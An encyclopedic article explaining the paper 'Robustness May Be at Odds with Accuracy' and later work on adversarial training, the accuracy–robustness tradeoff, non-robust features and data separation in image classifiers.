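# "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" and perceptually aligned gradients

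## Adversarial training and the accuracy it costs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT, reports that image classifiers trained to withstand deliberate tampering make more mistakes on ordinary images. The researchers proved that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable on one artificial data distribution. They also observed that tamper-resistant classifiers react to edges and shapes that a person would recognise.

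An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but someone who knows a network can usually take a picture that it labels correctly, change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and get a wrong label with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. These examples first raised concerns about security, because engineers were putting classifiers into driverless cars, face recognition and malware detection.

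The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the adversary (the imagined attacker) may make to an image. It is meaningful only with a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If all of them move by eight levels, the ℓ2 length is about 1.74 when values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The same ε is therefore a much tighter limit in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞.

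Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. For large networks, researchers can rarely find the worst case, so they report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and the true robust accuracy may be lower.

Most attacks use the input gradient, which is the derivative of a model's loss or class score with respect to each pixel. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker uses the sign of the gradient at each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken that pixel.

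### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over images x with labels y. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, puts an attack inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

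In the inner maximization, the adversary looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimization. If that loss is near zero, no perturbation within the budget fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses.

The usual way to tackle the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one move:

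x ← project( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

The sign moves every pixel value up or down by the same step α, and the projection pulls back any value that has left the budget. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point inside the budget. If a pixel value is originally 120, the adversary can set it anywhere from 112 to 128. Say the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient is positive at every step. The value climbs to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays. This happens to all the pixels in a batch of images at once. The training program then computes the gradient with respect to θ, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and updates the model. Each update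 takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

The loss is a complicated function of the pixels, so PGD could easily stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. It found many different maxima, but their losses were similar, and none was much higher than the rest. For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at the inner maximum also gives a direction that improves the whole objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

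A weaker inner attack is not enough for adversarial training. Networks trained with a single gradient step at large budgets overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that step produces and had no resistance to PGD. Measured robustness also depends on the attack used for testing. One PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

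### The measured loss

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard residual networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and the others adversarially at several budgets. Normal training gave 92.20% standard accuracy and almost no robustness. The table lists standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent, with each model tested at the budget in its row.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half perturbed | Adversarial training |
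|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20 / 0.99 | 90.13 / 69.10 | 89.64 / 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 92.20 / 0.08 | 88.27 / 55.60 | 86.54 / 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 92.20 / 0.00 | 84.72 / 37.56 | 79.57 / 41.93 |

Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 2.6 points at the smallest of three budgets, 5.7 at the next and 12.6 at the largest, so the drop slightly more than doubles each time the budget doubles. At a very small ℓ2 budget of 20/255, it lowered standard accuracy by less than half a point, to 91.77%, and raised robust accuracy from 45.60% to 84.70%.

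A network that never sees a clean image in training might do badly on clean images for that reason alone, so Tsipras and colleagues also trained with unmodified images in half of each batch (middle column). At 8/255, this raised standard accuracy by 5.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points, so the tradeoff between the two remained.

Part of the accuracy loss depends on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues made the layers ten times as wide, adversarial training at the same budget of 8/255 lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, a drop of about 8 points instead of 12.6. They argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between the classes, since it must keep a whole box around each image on the correct side. A network with too little capacity therefore loses clean accuracy in gaining any robustness, and their smallest networks predicted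 the same class for every input.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

If the two accuracies pull against each other, a designer would like to choose the balance directly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an adversary. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that an adversary can push across its decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it.

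The conflict appears when points are spread evenly along a line and the label flips every ε, where ε is also the perturbation budget. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error, labels every point correctly. But every point is within ε of a flip, so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary to cross, so its robust error is also 50%.

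Neither error has a useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both with smooth stand-ins. Their training method, TRADES, minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities, L is the cross-entropy loss and β is the weight on the second term. (They write the weight as 1/λ.) The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second compares the model's output on the perturbed image with its own output on the clean one, and the true label does not enter. It penalises any change of mind within the budget, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The inner search is again PGD, with one practical wrinkle: at x′ = x the gradient is exactly zero, so the search needs a little random noise to get going.

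With a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), raising β traded standard accuracy for robust accuracy, as intended. The model had 91.31% standard and 26.53% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. The trade became less favorable as β increased. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered standard accuracy by about 4, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered standard accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, going from β = 0.1 to β = 5 lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

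The size of the tradeoff also depends on the training method. On the larger network that Zhang and colleagues used for their main comparison, TRADES with β = 1 reached 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES was better on both measures, so plain adversarial training had lost somewhat more accuracy than necessary. Raising β to 6 increased robust accuracy to 56.61% but lowered standard accuracy to 84.92%.

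### When adversarial training raises accuracy

Before these measurements, there was good reason to expect the opposite, that adversarial training would improve accuracy on clean images. Practitioners routinely add cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each image to their training sets, because a good model should ignore such changes. It should also ignore tiny pixel changes, and adversarial training supplies the most confusing ones available, so it could be seen as the ultimate form of data augmentation.

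Tsipras and colleagues tested that view by training models against ℓ2 adversaries of different strengths on increasing amounts of data. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that they had reduced to a few broad animal classes. With few examples, adversarial training could raise standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and on the full datasets the robust models were generally less accurate than the standard ones. They argue that a small sample cannot by itself teach a model which variations to ignore, so forcing it to ignore some does more good than harm. With enough data, the model no longer needs that help but is still restricted.

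"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports a small exception to the pattern that adversarial training lowers accuracy. On the full MNIST training set, adversarial training at the smallest perturbation budgets reached 99.36% (ℓ∞) and 99.41% (ℓ2) test accuracy, against 99.31% for ordinary training. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so these gains amount to five and ten images, too few to support a conclusion.

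A firmer exception came from ImageNet itself. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) raised the standard accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2% with a method they named AdvProp. They wanted to improve accuracy on clean and naturally difficult images, not to defend against an attacker. They trained on clean and perturbed images together, with perturbation budgets mostly of 4/255 or less. They used separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values by the mean and variance of the current batch, for the clean and perturbed images because they suspected that pooled statistics would suit neither. At test time they used only the layers for clean images.

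When Xie and colleagues ran clean images through the discarded layers instead, the same EfficientNet-B7 scored 83.3%, below the ordinary model. AdvProp's gain therefore appears only when those layers are left out at test time. The network's architecture also matters. On EfficientNet-B7, mixing clean and perturbed images with a single set of layers already reached 85.1%, but the same mixing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on ResNet-50, an older and smaller design, and by 1.4 points on the much deeper ResNet-200. Xie and colleagues suggested that the small perturbation budget and the stronger network helped EfficientNet-B7, but left open why architecture matters so much. AdvProp did improve ResNet-50, by 0.4 points in their experiments and 0.8 in a re-implementation for *Fast AdvProp* (2022).

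The gain seems easier to get in language models. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) raised the score of BERT-base, an early language model from Google, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. The method perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the model, and was used only during fine-tuning, the short final stage in which a pretrained model learns a particular task. A perturbed embedding generally matches no actual word, so an attacker could not type it in. Zhu and colleagues said they were interested in the effect on generalisation, not in producing real adversarial text. Fine-tuning sets can also be small (some in GLUE have only a few thousand examples), so the result looks more like an example of what the data-size experiment found than a contradiction of it.

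The worst-case search may not always be what helps. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, reports that a configuration with FreeLB tied exactly with one that used a penalty for inconsistent predictions, which needed less compute. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

### The wording of the claim

In their ICLR 2019 abstract, Tsipras and colleagues wrote that "there exists an inherent tension" between adversarial robustness and standard generalisation. They changed this to "there may exist" in the abstract posted online with their September 2019 revision. The revised paper itself still has the older phrase in its abstract, but uses "might" in its introduction and conclusion. The theorem did not need the hedge, because it concerns a distribution that the researchers defined themselves, but the hedge matters when extending the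 result to photographs.

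## The theorem and the idea of non-robust features

To explain the accuracy loss, Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial classification problem simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones, where a feature is just a number, like a pixel value:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1

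The adversary may move every feature by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ budget.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. Its mean is +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, but its noise has a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features leaves the mean unchanged and shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. Its sign is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature, so a learner trained only for standard accuracy will rely on the weak features.

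Now the adversary shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. If y = +1, the mean of every weak feature drops from +0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean for the other class. The sign of the weak features' average now matches the label about 0.1% of the time, although each feature has moved by only a small fraction of its noise. The strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so a shift of less than 1 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has 95% accuracy, both standard and robust, for any ε below 1.

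Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the weak features non-robust, but which features are robust depends on the norm. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget just over 1 can flip the sign of x₁. If the same adversary spreads that budget over the 10,000 weak features, each moves by about 0.01, and their average still gives the right label about 98% of the time. The weak features are therefore safer to use against that adversary.

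### Theorem 2.1 and its proof

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Theorem 2.1 rules this out. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then for any ε of at least 2η

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

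The proof needs only the adversary from the example, who shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label and leaves x₁ alone. After the shift, the weak features have exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. Say that the weak features "point to" a label when they have that label's distribution. Two probabilities, each averaged over the two labels, then describe any classifier:

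- A is the probability that it contradicts both x₁ and the weak features when they point to the same label.
- B is the probability that it sides with x₁ when they point to different labels.

The argument has four steps.

1. Without an adversary, the weak features point to the true label. With probability p, x₁ agrees with them, and the classifier errs if it contradicts both. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and the classifier errs if it sides with x₁. Its standard error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B.
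2. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. With probability p, x₁ is right, and the classifier is correct if it sides with x₁. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong too, and the classifier is correct only if it contradicts both. Its robust accuracy is therefore pB + (1 − p)A.
3. By assumption, pA + (1 − p)B is at most δ. Multiplying both sides by p/(1 − p) gives pB + A · p²/(1 − p) ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).
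4. Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side of step 3 is therefore at least as large as the robust accuracy in step 2, which proves the bound.

The conflict comes from B. A classifier that follows x₁ is wrong on the 5% of clean inputs where x₁ is wrong, but right on 95% of attacked inputs. For each point of standard accuracy that a classifier gives up this way, it gains 19 points of robust accuracy.

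The bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound would hold. At δ = 0.05 it allows 95% robust accuracy, which the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves. At smaller values of δ, classifiers that mix strategies can get arbitrarily close to the bound. Suppose there are so many weak features that their average is practically never wrong, and a classifier uses x₁ on a random 20% of inputs and the average on the rest. Its standard accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 100% = 99%, and its robust accuracy is 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

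Every classifier has some A and some B, so the theorem covers deep networks as well as simple rules, regardless of the training method or the amount of data. It also covers the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is defined using the true distribution. The theorem therefore describes a different limitation from the one in an earlier model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, where robust learning needs many more examples but enough data removes the conflict.

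Some later accounts make the result look narrower than it is. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) present the example only for linear classifiers, which take the sign of a weighted sum of features. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) keeps the general form, in which every robust classifier has to give up the weak features.

Theorem 2.2 is about training and applies only to linear classifiers, specifically soft-margin support vector machines, whose loss penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. If η is at least 4/√d (0.04 for 10,000 weak features, slightly more than in the example) and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Adversarial training gives accuracy p on both measures. A weak feature with weight w moves the score by ηw in the right direction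 on average, while the adversary can move the score by εw in the wrong direction. When ε is 2η or more, the feature does net harm, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero. Ordinary training does not find a robust classifier in this problem, although one with 95% accuracy exists.

Exact results for other simple models show that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is common but not universal. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the best achievable combinations of standard and adversarial error for Gaussian inputs and finds a tradeoff even with infinite data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies two Gaussian classes with equal spread in all directions and an ℓ2 adversary. If the classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal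 classifier is also the most robust. If one class is more common, no classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust, because the adversary in effect brings the classes closer together, which moves the optimal boundary further towards the rarer class. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a tradeoff also arises for simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

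### A linear test on handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real data behave like the artificial problem by training linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7 in MNIST. The worst ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label is greater than about ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.2, the robust model gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, as this calculation predicts. The standard model gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels.

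On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test figures for the robust model must contain an error, because its listed robust accuracy is higher than its standard accuracy, which is impossible.

The researchers also used standard training to fit a linear classifier to only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained model. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. But some weak correlations in a finite training set arise by chance, just as a fair coin can come up heads slightly more than half the time. The digit experiment does not separate these from weak correlations that also hold for new images, and only the latter can cause a trade-off between robustness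 and test accuracy.

### Do photographs contain non-robust features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, took up this question for photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after the adversary changes each image, within its allowed limits, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. In the worked example, the average for x₁ is 0.90 before the attack and 0.84 after it, while the average for a weak feature goes from 0.03 to −0.03. A deep network's features are much harder to isolate, so Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets in which only one kind of feature, robust or non-robust, should be useful.

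Their first construction began with an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took a second, randomly chosen image and altered it by gradient descent until the network's last layer before the output had nearly the same values for both images. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Whatever else remains of the second image is unrelated to that label, so the useful features should be mainly those that the robust network uses. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure starting from a standard network. The table gives accuracies in percent, with ℓ2 budgets.

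| Training images and method | Standard | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt with robust network, ordinary training | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt with standard network, ordinary training | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Training a new network on the images rebuilt with the robust network made it considerably robust without adversarial training, though much less robust than adversarial training would. The same happened when the new network had a different architecture, so the robustness did not come simply from passing on the old network's weights. Vulnerability therefore depends at least partly on the data.

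In the second construction, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each image, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture that plainly shows a cat may be labelled "deer". If adversarial perturbations were just quirks of one network, a new network trained on this set would learn nothing that helped it classify real photographs.

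The new networks did well on the original test images with their correct labels. With random targets, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on the reduced version of ImageNet. The stricter variant assigned each class a fixed target class, so that all cats, for example, were labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes in this set would label real cats "deer" and get the whole test set wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to identify the target class in ordinary photographs.

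Such patterns would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both networks learn from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, with replies, in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) noted that a small perturbation can also contain a faint trace of a robust feature. With random targets, the visible content of the images is unrelated to the new labels, so a network could learn from that trace alone. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*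 that they had designed the variant with fixed targets for this reason. In that variant, the robust features strongly indicate the wrong class, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. This answers the objection for the 43.7% result, but the 63.3% result probably overstates what non-robust features can do alone.

The strongest objection came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Its attack searched for perturbations that made one network predict the target class while ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still classified the image correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the network under attack 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

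Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, labelling each class as the next one. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of test images correctly. One trained on his own examples classified 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. This second network had learned the visible shapes and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

He also showed that vulnerability can arise even when the data have no non-robust features. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this data. He trained a deep network until it fitted nearly all of the 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and it failed on almost every test image when each pixel could change by up to 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so memorising the wrong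 labels had caused the weakness.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and so removing bugs from models will not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that other networks learn nothing from training on them, which fits the link they had proposed between transfer and useful features. The reply is sound, but the claim it defends is narrower than the original title suggests.

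Nakkiran also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all real data, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness in their definition, which includes combinations of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They argued that their experiment is stricter than the definition. If the perturbations had changed only the useless part of such a combination, the network trained on the fixed targets would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class and failed on the test set.

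The relabelling experiment is good evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features, but it does not measure how much accuracy a classifier must lose without them. In the worked example, that loss is about five percentage points, because nothing else in the input can correct the strong feature when it is wrong. In photographs, robust features might be enough to identify every object, and standard networks might use non-robust features only because they are available. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem of this kind where ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

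## Whether image data force the tradeoff

The relabelling experiments did not show how much accuracy a classifier must lose if it ignores non-robust features. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that it need not lose any on standard image datasets. They first measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

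| Dataset | Closest pair, both training images | Closest pair, test and training image | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An adversary can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart. For CIFAR-10, 2ε is 0.062, and the closest pair with different labels is more than three times that distance apart. The last two rows leave out a few bad examples, such as three ImageNet photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog.

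### A perfect classifier for separated data

A data distribution is r-separated if any two examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues proved that for every such distribution, there is a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against perturbations smaller than r. The classifier assigns each input the class of the nearest possible example.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. An example of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r. It is then less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still predicts y. If the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes held for all possible images, r would be 0.106. After a perturbation of 0.031, an image would be at most 0.031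 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others.

The classifier in the proof uses every image that could belong to a class, including those that nobody has photographed. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect classifier exists without giving a way to learn it, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained were far from perfect. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% standard accuracy and no robustness to ten-step PGD. They trained their most robust network with TRADES and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. It had 52.32% robust accuracy, and its standard accuracy was 84.69%, about nine points below that of the ordinary network.

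They attributed the remaining loss to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under attack, it classified about 93% of training images and 44% of test images correctly.

They also trained networks with access to the test set to check that ordinary architectures can represent an accurate and robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images. The architecture therefore has enough capacity for a robust classifier on these images, but the result is not evidence about new ones.

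### Separated samples from an inseparable distribution

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about distributions, while they measured finite samples. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain almost none. They also reject the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues as a model of images because it is not r-separated. Its weak features have normally distributed noise, which can take any value, so examples of opposite classes can lie arbitrarily close together.

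However, samples from that artificial distribution would pass the same test. With the earlier values of 10,000 weak features, η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, the test requires a distance of only 2ε = 0.12 between examples with opposite labels. Neither paper calculates how far apart such examples would be. The difference between two of them in any one weak feature is normal, with mean ±0.06 and standard deviation √2, so it exceeds 3 in absolute value with a probability of about 3.4%. The probability that none of the 10,000 differences does so is about 0.966^10,000, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁰. A dataset of 60,000 examples has about 900 million pairs with opposite labels, so the chance that any pair differs by 3 or less in every weak feature is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

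The artificial data would thus appear separated by at least 25 times the required distance, compared with 3.4 times for CIFAR-10. This is because independent noise in thousands of dimensions keeps almost any two examples far apart, whatever their labels. A classifier based on distances to those 60,000 examples would also have perfect standard and robust accuracy on them, like the networks trained with the test set. But on new examples, Theorem 2.1 limits any classifier with 99% standard accuracy to 19% robust accuracy.

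Yang and colleagues compared the real labels with random ones and found larger minimum distances between classes with the real labels, so the separation of photographs is not only an effect of dimension. This comparison does not show how close an unseen cat image can come to some possible dog image. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on data and robustness, lists the lack of a standard way to measure class separation in real datasets as an open problem. The measurements by Yang and colleagues show that the adversary cannot turn one dataset image into another of a different class, but they cannot rule out the kind of conflict in Theorem 2.1.

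### The evidence from human vision

A better reason to expect that a robust and accurate classifier exists is that people are one. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice. Anyone who recognises the original photograph will therefore also recognise the perturbed one.

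Tsipras and colleagues gave two replies to this argument in their 2019 paper. First, people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people are insensitive to. Second, even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy when adversarial training takes those features away.

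Given the first reply, human vision proves only that a classifier can be robust at human accuracy. A model that is more accurate than people might still have to give up that advantage to become robust. The second reply is plausible and fits the relabelling experiments, but it attributes the loss to the models and how they learn rather than to the images. If that is the cause, better training could in principle remove the loss.

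### Too little data

One possible cause of the tradeoff is a shortage of training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of d-dimensional points, each normally distributed around its own centre. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. For a fixed ℓ∞ perturbation budget, any learning method then needs at least √d examples to become robust, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55.

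They saw a similar shortage in practice. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Their theory explains why robust accuracy is hard to achieve, but does not by itself explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images.

Robust classification can require more data than standard classification even when the classes are separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied data that some linear classifier can separate with perfect robustness. With n examples in d dimensions, the standard error can fall in proportion to 1/n, while for some distributions no method gets the robust error below the order of d/n. This dependence on d disappears if the classes are separated by clearly more than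 the perturbation budget requires. Photographs may have this wider separation, but the result covers only linear classifiers, and no linear rule on raw pixels separates cats from dogs.

Raghunathan and colleagues explained how adding correct examples can lower standard accuracy. Suppose a target value is a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights 1, 0 and some third number. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight. A learner that chooses the smallest weights consistent with the data sets the other two to 0. Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target shows only that the first two weights add up to 1, so the learner sets both to ½. This reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to ½ but raises the error in the second from 0 to ½. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, predictions get worse overall.

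Their second illustration fits a curve to a staircase. With few training points, the smoothest curve is nearly a straight line, which follows the staircase well overall. Adding slightly shifted copies of the points, with correct heights, forces the curve to be flat around each original point. The smoothest curve that does this swings far from the staircase where data are scarce. The staircase itself is both accurate and robust. The extra error shrinks as the number of training points grows.

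In their CIFAR-10 experiments too, the accuracy lost through adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and they suggested that it might vanish with unlimited data. This is a long extrapolation from 50,000 training images. It also conflicts with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training improved accuracy on small training sets and reduced it on large ones. In 2020, Min and colleagues proved that, for simple models facing a weak adversary, the accuracy loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. The two experiments may therefore have covered different parts of that curve. The loss remains if the adversary is strong enough to change the true answer.

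### Classifiers that are too simple

Robust classifiers may also have to be more complex than accurate ones. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. With enough features, a simple majority vote is almost always right. But an adversary who can move each feature by ½ can overturn the vote, because the features favour the correct label by only 0.02 on average. Every linear classifier has this weakness. A classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 undoes the attack completely and loses no accuracy.

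Schmidt and colleagues found that the same technique helps on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. It does not help with the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model, which vary continuously.

In Nakkiran's second example, one fragile feature reveals the label, while the others determine it only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the fragile feature, but the adversary can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. His examples prove that the complexity of the classifier can cause a tradeoff, but not that it does so for photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that it does, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images.

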